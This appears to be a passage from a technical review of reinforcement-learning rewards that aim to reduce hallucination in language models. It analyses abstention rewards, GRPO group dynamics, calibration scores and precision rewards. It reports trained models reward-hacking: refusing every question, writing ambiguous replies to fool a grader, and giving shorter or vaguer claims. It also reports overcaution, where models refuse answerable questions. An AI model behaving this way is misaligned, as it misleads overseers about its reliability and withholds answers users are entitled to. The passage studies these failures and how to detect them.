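Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 for "I don't know" consistently reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, and that larger models tolerate higher rewards, but their results only partly support this. Before training, when the models could choose "I don't know", Granite answered 48.6% of the questions wrong and Qwen 27.3%. Training with a reward of −0.25 lowered Granite's error rate by about 2 points and raised Qwen's. The clearest useful reduction in errors was Qwen's with a reward of 0.3, but its right answers also fell by about a quarter, from 65.4% to 48.0%. The test set had only about 100 questions,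 so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Starting accuracy explains much of the contrast between the two models. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% right, so answering everything would earn it an average of −0.06 per question, while refusing everything would earn 0.3 if each refusal is rewarded with 0.3. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, and it earned about 0.50 by answering selectively. Model size may also matter, but comparing two models from different developers isn't enough to separate its effect from that of accuracy.

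Accuracy also doesn't fully explain how often a model abstains. Llama's starting accuracy was 48.8%, close to Granite's, but with a reward of 0.5 it abstained on only a third of the questions. This may be because Llama had documents to work with, and it may be easier to judge whether a page contains an answer than whether a remembered fact is right.

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave Llama the highest truthfulness score, 37.2, compared with 30.8 for −0.5 and 34.7 for 0.5. But the truthfulness score also counts each abstention as 0, the same as that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best abstention reward therefore depends on how much users value an abstention.

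A reward cannot reinforce a reply that the model never gives. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and after training with a reward of −0.25 it never did. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right ones from 46% to 35%.

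### Full marks for "I don't know"

The binary retrieval-augmented reward has a break-even confidence of 100%, so abstaining is the better choice whenever the model has any doubt, and only the KL penalty keeps the model answering in those cases.

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the penalty, β. Suppose training can change how often the model abstains but not how often its attempts are right. The abstention rate that maximizes reward minus penalty is then given by

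new odds of abstaining = old odds × e^((a − E)/β)

E is the average reward for attempting an answer. The table shows the resulting abstention rates for a model that initially abstains on 10% of questions, regardless of its confidence.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Full marks for abstaining, β = 0.5 | Full marks for abstaining, β = 0.1 | TruthRL's reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 23% | under 1% |
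| 50% | 23% | 94% | 10% |
| 20% | 35% | 99.7% | 98% |

Giving full marks for abstaining raises the abstention rate at every confidence level, and a weaker penalty raises it further. TruthRL's reward lowers the rate above 50% confidence, so the model keeps its well-founded answers even when the penalty is weak. The values of β are illustrative, since real training programs scale the reward and the penalty differently, but the pattern fits the sharp rise in abstentions that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B.

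### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write a number between 0 and 1 after its reasoning, and base part of the reward on how accurate that number is. The hard part is choosing a formula that gives a model that is 60% sure the most reward for writing 0.6.

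A reward that adds the model's stated confidence, s, when it is right and subtracts s when it is wrong encourages overconfidence. A model that is 60% sure gets 0.2s on average, so it should always state 1. Two older formulas from statistics solve this problem. The Brier score penalizes the model by the square of the difference between s and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithmic score gives log(s) for a right answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one, both of which are negative or zero.

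If the true chance of being right is p, the average Brier charge is

p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated number s, and the first term is zero only when s equals p. For the logarithmic score, the average is p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s). Its slope is p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is also zero only at s = p. The table gives the average reward under each formula for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

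| Stated confidence | Obvious formula | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.40 | minus infinity |

The Brier score's penalty for a confident error is at most 1 point, while the logarithmic score's penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. The logarithmic score therefore discourages false certainty more strongly, but in training a single confident error could outweigh the rest of a group unless the program caps the penalty. According to Wei and colleagues' comparison of methods, *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the logarithmic score, and the earlier method SaySelf uses a rescaled Brier score.

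Used alone, either score leaves a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, while a model that tries, is right 60% of the time and says so has an average Brier score of −0.24. Scoring only the stated confidence, after fixing the answer, would close the loophole. Damani and colleagues instead add a point for a right answer, which makes the average reward

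p² − (s − p)²

A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 then earns 0, and an honest attempt earns p² on average, or 0.36 when p is 60%. The model therefore gains by being right more often and by stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved accuracy and calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy). They also used the stated confidence to weight several sampled answers to the same question, which improved accuracy further.

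Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. This is a problem if the reader ignores the model's stated confidence. But a program can hide any answer below a chosen confidence, so the same model can serve one use that needs 50% confidence and another that needs 90%. A model trained on TruthRL's reward has a single threshold built in, and changing it requires another training run.

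## Training that ends in always answering or always refusing

Training can leave a model answering every question or refusing every question, even when the break-even confidence shows that another behaviour would earn more reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a refusal also earned 0, the trained model got 49.3% of the test questions right, but when a refusal earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of them. A refusal reward of 0.05 puts the break-even confidence at 5%, so a model that can get half the questions right would have earned more reward by answering nearly all of them.

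### Groups of eight

GRPO rates each answer relative to its group rather than against the break-even point, so which answers become more likely depends on the mix in the group. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight under TruthRL's reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Group | Mean reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
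| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.25 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.50 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstaining | −0.88 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 abstaining | +0.13 | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstaining | −0.13 | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 abstaining | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 8 wrong | −1 | – | – | 0 |

The top two groups behave as the 50% break-even confidence predicts. The model can get stuck in the bottom two, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. It gets no signal that it could have answered when all eight answers abstain, and no update towards abstaining when all eight are wrong.

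The size of the penalty for errors also stops mattering when attempts become rare. A single attempt among seven abstentions gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that the break-even confidence then returns to 50%, whatever value the designer chose.

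### How a right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

If two of the eight answers in a group are right, a right-or-wrong reward gives the other six an advantage of −0.58 each, whether they are wrong or abstain. If none are right, every advantage is zero. This reward can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

Wei and colleagues tracked how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained during training. With the right-or-wrong reward, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing. With TruthRL's reward, the model kept abstaining on some questions. Its share of abstentions rose in groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained an abstention and at least one right answer.

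Wei and colleagues also tried giving 1 point for abstaining on any question that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts before training. Under the right-or-wrong reward, this reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% on average across four question sets with documents, but it didn't improve results under TruthRL's reward. They think the labels marking these questions went out of date as the model learned.

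### How a penalty for errors ends in blanket refusal

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL's reward to train the same Llama model to answer from memory on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model quickly began abstaining more often, and its share of right answers fell. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, it soon refused every question and stopped learning.

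To find out why, they sampled eight answers per question from Llama and from Qwen2.5-7B. Among the groups of eight that mixed abstentions with other answers, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Training on these groups makes the model more likely to abstain under any scheme that rewards an abstention more than an error, even if the difference is only 0.05.

This explains why a model learns to refuse questions it can't answer, but not why it also refuses ones it can. In August 2026, Che and colleagues offered an explanation based on a simplified model of the decision to answer. If training could set the refusal rate for each question separately, each rate would settle close to the right decision. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, and "I don't know" is the same phrase each time. If answering everything loses points on average, training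 lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right.

The KL penalty should resist this, but it weakens as the model approaches total refusal. Let v be the log-odds that the model answers, v₀ their starting value, m the average reward for answering, and β the strength of the penalty. The update to v is proportional to

P(answer) × P(refuse) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

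Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull back towards the original model. The two probabilities in front multiply both terms. Their product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull back weakens along with the push.

The KL penalty is also small compared with the reward gained by always refusing. Before training, Gao and colleagues' Llama got 38.7% of the Natural Questions right and 55.3% wrong, and refused 6.0%, for an average reward of about −0.17. Refusing everything would raise the average to 0. If the model began with a 6% chance of refusing each question, always refusing would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.06), or about 2.8. With Gao and colleagues' β of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.003. It would outweigh the gain only if β were about 60 times larger.

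The average reward rises from −0.17 to 0 during the collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. Che and colleagues report that, within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. But their theorems don't cover ordinary language models, in which the same layers determine both whether to answer and what to say, and their evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model is a single run.

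Wei and colleagues may have avoided this collapse partly because their Llama model started closer to the break-even point. On CRAG questions with documents, it was already right more often than wrong, so refusing everything would have lowered its reward. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-7B, answering the same questions from memory, also started at about −0.17 and still attempted a third of them after TruthRL. Gao and colleagues had their models answer in at most 64 tokens without reasoning first, which may also have made a difference.

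### Caution comes before correctness

Refusing is also easier to learn than answering correctly, because a model can refuse every question with the same reply, while each correct answer needs a different fact or line of reasoning. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 paper from Peking University and Xiaomi, tracked MiMo-7B on TriviaQA over 140 training updates. The hallucination rate dropped steeply before update 40, while accuracy barely rose. Accuracy improved substantially only after the hallucination rate had levelled off.

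Refusals can take over early in training, before the model has learned to earn rewards by answering. Zhang and colleagues' model had to learn to run several searches before it could answer well, but it could refuse immediately. When they fine-tuned it on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, it no longer collapsed into refusals. Even with a refusal reward of 0.8, it refused only 44.1% of the questions. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL also collapsed into refusals when they skipped its similar preparatory stage.

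Caution learned this way can depend on an instruction in the prompt. The Peking University and Xiaomi researchers trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The same model can therefore appear cautious in a test that includes the instruction and guess in a product that doesn't. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation.

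### KARL

KARL, which Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in April 2026, changes the reward for abstaining depending on the other answers in the group. If at least one of the eight answers is right, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.58 under KARL instead of +0.30.

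This reward alone doesn't prevent models from learning to refuse early in training, because it still favours abstaining when a group has no right answers. Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which provides no training signal for groups without a right answer, and the other half use KARL's reward. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

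The table shows results on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama: right | wrong | abstained | Qwen: right | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

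KARL is the only method in the table that cut errors and raised the share of right answers for both models. The right-or-wrong reward did so for Llama but increased Qwen's errors. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training, KARL cut Llama's errors from 43.9% to 9.5% and raised its right answers from 55.8% to 57.7%. But the right-or-wrong reward produced far more right answers than KARL on Natural Questions, so KARL's caution still keeps accuracy below what the model could have reached.

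With Llama, KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward even on the measure that reward trains for, which counts 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. KARL averages 0.26 and the model trained directly on that score averages 0.23, so training with the fixed reward stopped short of the best available behaviour. With Qwen, TruthRL's reward does better, averaging 0.07 to KARL's 0.02. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because they use a reliability score from earlier work that gives more credit for attempting an answer.

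Qwen's high error rate may come from KARL's all-or-nothing test of whether the model can answer a question. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly, and seven of its eight samples attempt it. At least one attempt will be right 52% of the time, and KARL will then penalize the abstention as heavily as the wrong answers, even though nine in ten attempts fail. Smaller groups of samples encourage abstention instead, because they often contain no right answer to a question the model can sometimes answer. With four samples instead of eight, Llama's right answers fell to 32.2%.

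Two other variations ended with the model answering almost every question. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage never brought abstention back because the model produced no abstentions to reward. Its final answers were 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong. Training only on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time led to just 0.5% abstentions, presumably because almost every group contained a right answer.

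### TIAR

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) keeps TruthRL's reward but adjusts the advantage of abstentions after GRPO has calculated it. It adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of right answers among the group's attempts. In the group with two right answers and four wrong ones, p is 33%, so the advantage of an abstention rises from +0.30 to +0.63. With five right and one wrong, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

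Pan and colleagues first tried using 1 − 2p as the reward for abstaining. On hard questions this raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adjusting only the abstentions avoids this problem.

The adjustment reinforces the reward's existing push, since 1 − 2p changes sign at 50%, the same point as TruthRL's reward. It therefore does not counter the effect of the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from +2.65 to +3.65. When all eight responses are abstentions, the model still learns nothing.

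Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 updates on 656 CRAG questions. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which contains 31 sets of questions. Many of the questions are unanswerable because they lack necessary details, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The benchmark's main score, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified.

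The abstract claims that TIAR has the best abstention F1 in five of six categories. In the paper's main results, which use one question set per category, TIAR with Llama is best in one category and tied for best in another, and TIAR with Qwen is best in two and tied in one. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of the 31 question sets, but tossing a coin for each set would give 17 or more wins 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. With a single training run per method, these results don't establish that TIAR helps.

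### Telling caution from blanket refusal

Refusing every question is a form of reward hacking when the reward function rewards abstaining. The designer wants the model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but the grader gives "I don't know" the same reward on every question. A model that refuses everything has a hallucination rate of 0, so that metric can't reveal the problem, but three other measurements can.

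**Accuracy when the model has to guess.** A tester removes the option to abstain and compares accuracy before and after training. If accuracy has held up, the model still has the knowledge and is withholding it. This was the case for Qwen3-8B after training with the binary retrieval-augmented reward. Accuracy on the questions the model had refused is the most informative number. If the break-even confidence is 50%, getting 10% of those questions right means the refusals were justified, while getting 60% right means the model was refusing too much.

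**Refusals on questions the model can answer.** In Wei and colleagues' tests, Llama solved 83.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any fine-tuning. After R-Tuning taught it to say "I don't know" to factual questions beyond its knowledge, it refused 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. Its error rate was 6.4%, the lowest of the five versions compared, so it would have ranked first by hallucination rate. After TruthRL, the model solved 84.6% and refused 2.7%. In Gao and colleagues' tests, though, the TruthRL reward lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 64.3% to 53.4%, and it refused 28.1% of them.

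Refusing hard questions raises accuracy over attempted questions and can lower accuracy over all questions. Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table shows their results for the model they had fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

| Reward for refusing | Refused | Right, of all questions | Right, of attempted questions | Harmonic mean |
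|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Set for each question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 58.5% |

The model trained with a refusal reward of 0.8 has the highest accuracy on the questions it attempts, but it gives the fewest right answers. In the bottom row, Zhang and colleagues estimate in advance how often a model trained without a refusal reward gets each question right, and give a smaller reward for refusing the easier ones. The reward for refusing is 0.13 on a question that this model gets right half the time and 0.45 on the hardest questions. If a batch contains more refusals than the estimates predict, the program lowers the reward further.

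All three measurements depend on recognizing a refusal. Gao and colleagues noticed that when a language model graded replies as right, wrong or abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous replies. The grader could count such a reply as right if it happened to contain the answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. They now search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know", count any match as an abstention, and send only the remaining replies to the grader.

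## Shorter and vaguer answers

A model rewarded for factual precision can avoid errors without refusing to answer. It can make fewer claims, or claims too vague to be wrong, and its precision rises even though it knows no more than before.

### Why precision favours short answers

Suppose a model could include ten claims in a biography, with probabilities of being correct of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If it states all ten, its expected precision is the average, 78%. If it states only the first three, that rises to 98%. The last column of the table gives the probability that every stated claim is correct, assuming errors are independent, which determines the expected value of an all-or-nothing reward.

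| Claims stated, surest first | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Expected precision | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.79 | 2.21 | 78% | 5% |
| 8 | 6.89 | 1.11 | 86% | 27% |
| 5 | 4.79 | 0.21 | 96% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

Dropping a claim raises precision whenever the claim is less certain than the average of the others, even if it is very likely to be true. For example, dropping a claim that is 95% certain raises the precision of an answer whose other three claims average 98%. Cutting the biography from ten claims to three removes about two errors, but also nearly five correct statements. The incentive to cut continues until one claim is left.

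Small changes to the formula can move that stopping point. Chen and colleagues at Meta compute precision as S/(T + 1), to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. A single certain claim then scores only 0.5, and the example biography scores highest with six claims. This may explain why their results don't follow the usual pattern. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with this term as the only reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. In the paper's introduction, they report that training on factuality alone made answers much shorter, without giving the formula used in those runs.

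### How precision falls with length

Answers become less factually precise as they get longer, even without a factuality reward. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (May 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Their checker looks for each claim in Wikipedia and searches Google only if Wikipedia doesn't support it. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims.

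The longest biographies were 400 words longer than the shortest. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in that extra text were correct. A precision reward would still discourage the model from writing it.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, but the effect disappeared after that. The researchers also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The remaining sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.
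- **Long texts are harder to continue accurately.** GPT-4o wrote between 100 and 500 words on a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

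They conclude that the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is the main cause. It fits the ten-claim example, in which the model states its most certain claims first and has to use less certain ones as the answer gets longer. The evidence is indirect because they inferred GPT-4o's knowledge from its answers, and they tested no other model.

The result also gives a baseline for judging training methods. GPT-4o gained four points of precision just by being told to write 100 words instead of 500. If a method produces a similar gain and much shorter answers, it may have taught the model only to be brief.

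### Claim counts after training

The December 2025 runs by Peking University and Xiaomi, described in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, show how much answers can shrink. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 100 biography prompts from FActScore and 100 open questions from LongFact. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by their accuracy.

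| Test and training | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untrained | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, answer checked | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, answer and reasoning summary checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact, untrained | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, answer checked | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact, answer and reasoning summary checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

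When the reward checked only the answer, claim accuracy on biographies nearly doubled, but the number of correct claims fell by over 40%. On LongFact, where the model was already quite accurate, training removed about five correct claims for every wrong one.

Refusals account for part of the drop in claims on biographies. The researchers checked by hand and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. If the refusals contained no claims, the remaining answers averaged about 7.4 claims, compared with 5.2 across all answers. Refusals also raise the share of answers without a false claim, another of the paper's measures, because a reply with no claims counts as correct. That share rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals could account for about 30 percentage points of the 44%.

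The reward's penalty for answers with too little detail was at most 0.2 points. In the ten-claim example, an answer stating one claim would score about 0.79 on average even after the full penalty, while an answer stating all ten would score about 0.05 with no penalty. The paper describes the resulting brevity as reward hacking. Stronger rewards for detail can lengthen the answers, but they cause other problems.

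When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the binary retrieval-augmented reward, its biographies also shrank by more than half but kept almost all their correct claims. Correct claims made up only about 1% of the net reduction in claims, compared with about 18% in the Peking University and Xiaomi run that checked only the answer. About 29% of each model's claims were correct before training, so if claims had been deleted at random, correct claims would have made up about 29% of the reduction in both runs.

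Both rewards are all-or-nothing, but they differ in at least two ways that could explain the gap. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the KL penalty, while the Peking University and Xiaomi researchers removed it. The Peking University and Xiaomi judge also requires support for every factual statement, so an answer loses its whole reward if it includes a true detail missing from the documents, and the model gains by leaving such details out. The binary retrieval-augmented reward penalizes only contradictions, so including such details doesn't lower it.

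This comparison across papers isn't a controlled test, because the models, training prompts and test checkers also differed. The best evidence for the KL penalty comes from within Chen, Asai and colleagues' paper, where a weak penalty led to very short answers. They list the weight that caused this, 0.001, as the setting for their main Qwen3-8B run and use 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the strength needed probably varies between models. However, training without the penalty doesn't always reduce the number of correct claims. The Peking University and Xiaomi run that also checked a summary of the reasoning had no KL penalty, and the number of correct claims in its biographies rose.

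### Vague dates, praise and hedges

Counting claims doesn't detect vagueness, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one. Suppose an encyclopedia says that an actor was born on 13 July 1942. Under either rule for unsettled claims, "He was born in 1943" fails, but "He was born in the 20th century" passes and earns as much as the full date would.

A model can therefore raise its precision without shortening its answer. In the ten-claim example, if it replaces its five least certain claims with vague versions that are each 99% likely to be right, expected precision rises from 78% to 97%. The expected number of supported claims also rises, from 7.8 to 9.7, so the detail level goes up even though the answer is less informative.

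Some extractors leave out opinions, so generic praise such as calling someone "distinguished" has no effect on precision. The judge in the Peking University and Xiaomi runs labels opinions and disclaimers as needing no evidence and lets them pass, so an answer consisting only of praise and disclaimers would contain nothing that fails. If an extractor treats "made significant contributions to the law" as a factual claim, almost any page about a senior judge will support it. Praise is already common in untrained answers, so training would only have to make it more frequent. For example, Zhao and colleagues print 100-word and 200-word biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, and both mention his commitment to justice.

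The effect of a hedge depends on how the checker treats the hedging word. If the extractor turns "he was probably born in 1943" into "he was born in 1943", a wrong date still fails. If the extractor keeps "probably", the verifier may accept the claim, since a statement about likelihood is harder to contradict. The checker's instructions can prevent this. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) generates written rules for language-model judges, and one of its factuality rules favours phrases such as "it is said" for legends and other unverifiable subjects, but doesn't excuse checkable errors. Under this rule, an answer about Catalonia that includes Mallorca is wrong even if it hedges.

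A hedge can also be honest but uninformative. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Naming the uncertain detail is more useful. *LoGU* (2024), an earlier project on expressing uncertainty in long answers, sorts such statements into eight categories, including uncertainty about when someone won an award or where they were born.

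### Measuring the loss of detail

Researchers have rarely measured directly how much specificity a model loses under a factuality reward. The closest evidence is a single example in which Chen, Asai and colleagues found that VeriScore training had made a model's text more general. The same model also had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval, but that could come from trivially true statements or true but irrelevant ones rather than a loss of specificity.

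Ellinger and Groh measured how much information is lost when answers are vague, although they didn't use a factuality reward. They asked four models for the birth and death dates of well-known people and scored each correct answer by how far it narrowed down a period of 1,000 years, on a logarithmic scale. An exact date scores 1, a year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0.

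The table applies this scale to an invented model that is fairly sure of the decade but unsure of the exact date.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 99% | 0.17 |
| Decade | 95% | 0.29 |
| Year | 80% | 0.23 |
| Exact date | 50% | 0.00 |

A precision reward would favour an answer that gives only the century, because it is the most likely to be right. Ellinger and Groh's scale favours the decade, because a century is too vague to score well and a year is too likely to be wrong.

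In another test, a program shortened every date to a fixed level of precision. With Ministral 3 3B, keeping only the year raised accuracy from 38.4% to 74.5% and the average score from −0.24 to 0.15, so the model had often known the year but got the day or month wrong. With the much smaller LFM2.5-1.2B, keeping only the century raised accuracy from 13.8% to 87.1%, but the average score was only 0.03 because the answers were almost useless despite being mostly correct.

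Vagueness is more useful when it depends on the model's confidence. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about a person and fine-tuned the models to give the most precise value that at least 16 of the answers shared. After training, 69.5% of Ministral's dates were correct, fewer than with the year cap, but the average score was 0.30, twice the score with the cap. The three smaller models all did better than with the best fixed cap, though LFM's lead on dates was negligible. Gemma 4 31B did worse.

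In another test, on questions such as who wrote a book, a correct answer beat a wrong one, and the more specific of two correct answers won. A generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, before and after fine-tuning, because the models made so many errors.

Specificity is harder to measure for claims about things other than dates and places, because they have no fixed scale. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on which was more specific, or that the pair couldn't be ranked, only 68% of the time. *Granuscore* (2026) measures specificity automatically using a hierarchy of word meanings. On the pairs that people could rank, Ellinger and Groh found that a word count matched the human labels better than this measure did, and that combining the two worked best. Length is therefore a rough guide to specificity, but it would not detect a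 model that writes equally long answers in vaguer terms.

Language models may also have little built-in preference for specific answers over vague ones. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that models assigned to different endings for sentences such as "Toronto is located in". The models only slightly preferred specific endings such as Ontario over broader ones such as Canada. Current models may behave differently.

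### When a shorter answer is better

A shorter answer is better if the omitted claims would have done more harm than good, which depends on how bad an error is. The penalty that OpenAI proposes for errors on short questions also works for single claims. If the break-even confidence is t, the model should state every claim whose chance of being right is above t. In the ten-claim example, it should state eight claims when t is 50%, six when t is 75% and four when t is 90%, whereas rewarding precision alone would leave only one.

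The right level of detail also depends on the question. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, a paper from 2000, gives the example of the question "When did George Washington die?" The answers 1799, the 18th century and the second millennium are all correct, but only the first, and possibly the second, is useful. The paper notes that asking when he lived might call for a different level of detail.

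*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that models can game a reward for covering the items on a checklist. It adds a term that requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. By that standard, removing a true statement that doesn't help the reader improves the answer.

Making an uncertain claim less specific may be better than deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies this for long answers and, according to a summary in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), shows that less specific rewrites can outperform deletion. For example, saying that a botanist was born in the 1890s tells the reader more than leaving out her birth date.

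To tell whether a trained model's shorter answers are better, a tester can first compare the number of correct claims before and after training. Word counts are a poor substitute because, as Chen and colleagues at Meta note, false claims make an answer longer without adding detail. The model has become more selective if correct claims hold steady while wrong ones fall, but it is just saying less if both fall in similar proportions. Claim counts don't measure vagueness, so a tester also needs to check usefulness. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their model's answers on AlpacaEval became shorter, but its win rate without the adjustment for length stayed almost the same, at 59.3% compared with 59.4%.

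A tester can also ask the model for answers of the same length before and after training. If precision improves at both 100 and 500 words, brevity can't explain the gain. If it improves only when the model chooses its own length, the gain probably comes from shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend measures that combine precision with coverage for a similar reason.

Users could also choose the balance themselves. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to write biographies to a requested level of accuracy. They made the training examples by deleting the claims the model was least sure of until the rest met the target. When asked for complete accuracy, the trained model wrote biographies in which the checker supported every claim 23.6% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for 90% accuracy, it met the target 12.6% of the time,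 up from 5.5%. Fully supported biographies would have met the lower target too, so the model probably wrote much shorter ones when asked for complete accuracy.

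## Exploiting claim extraction and verifier errors

A model can also raise its score with long, specific answers if training leads it to exploit mistakes in the checking. Every step of the pipeline has a weak point, but evidence that training pushes models towards these weak points exists for only some steps.

### Repeated and trivial claims

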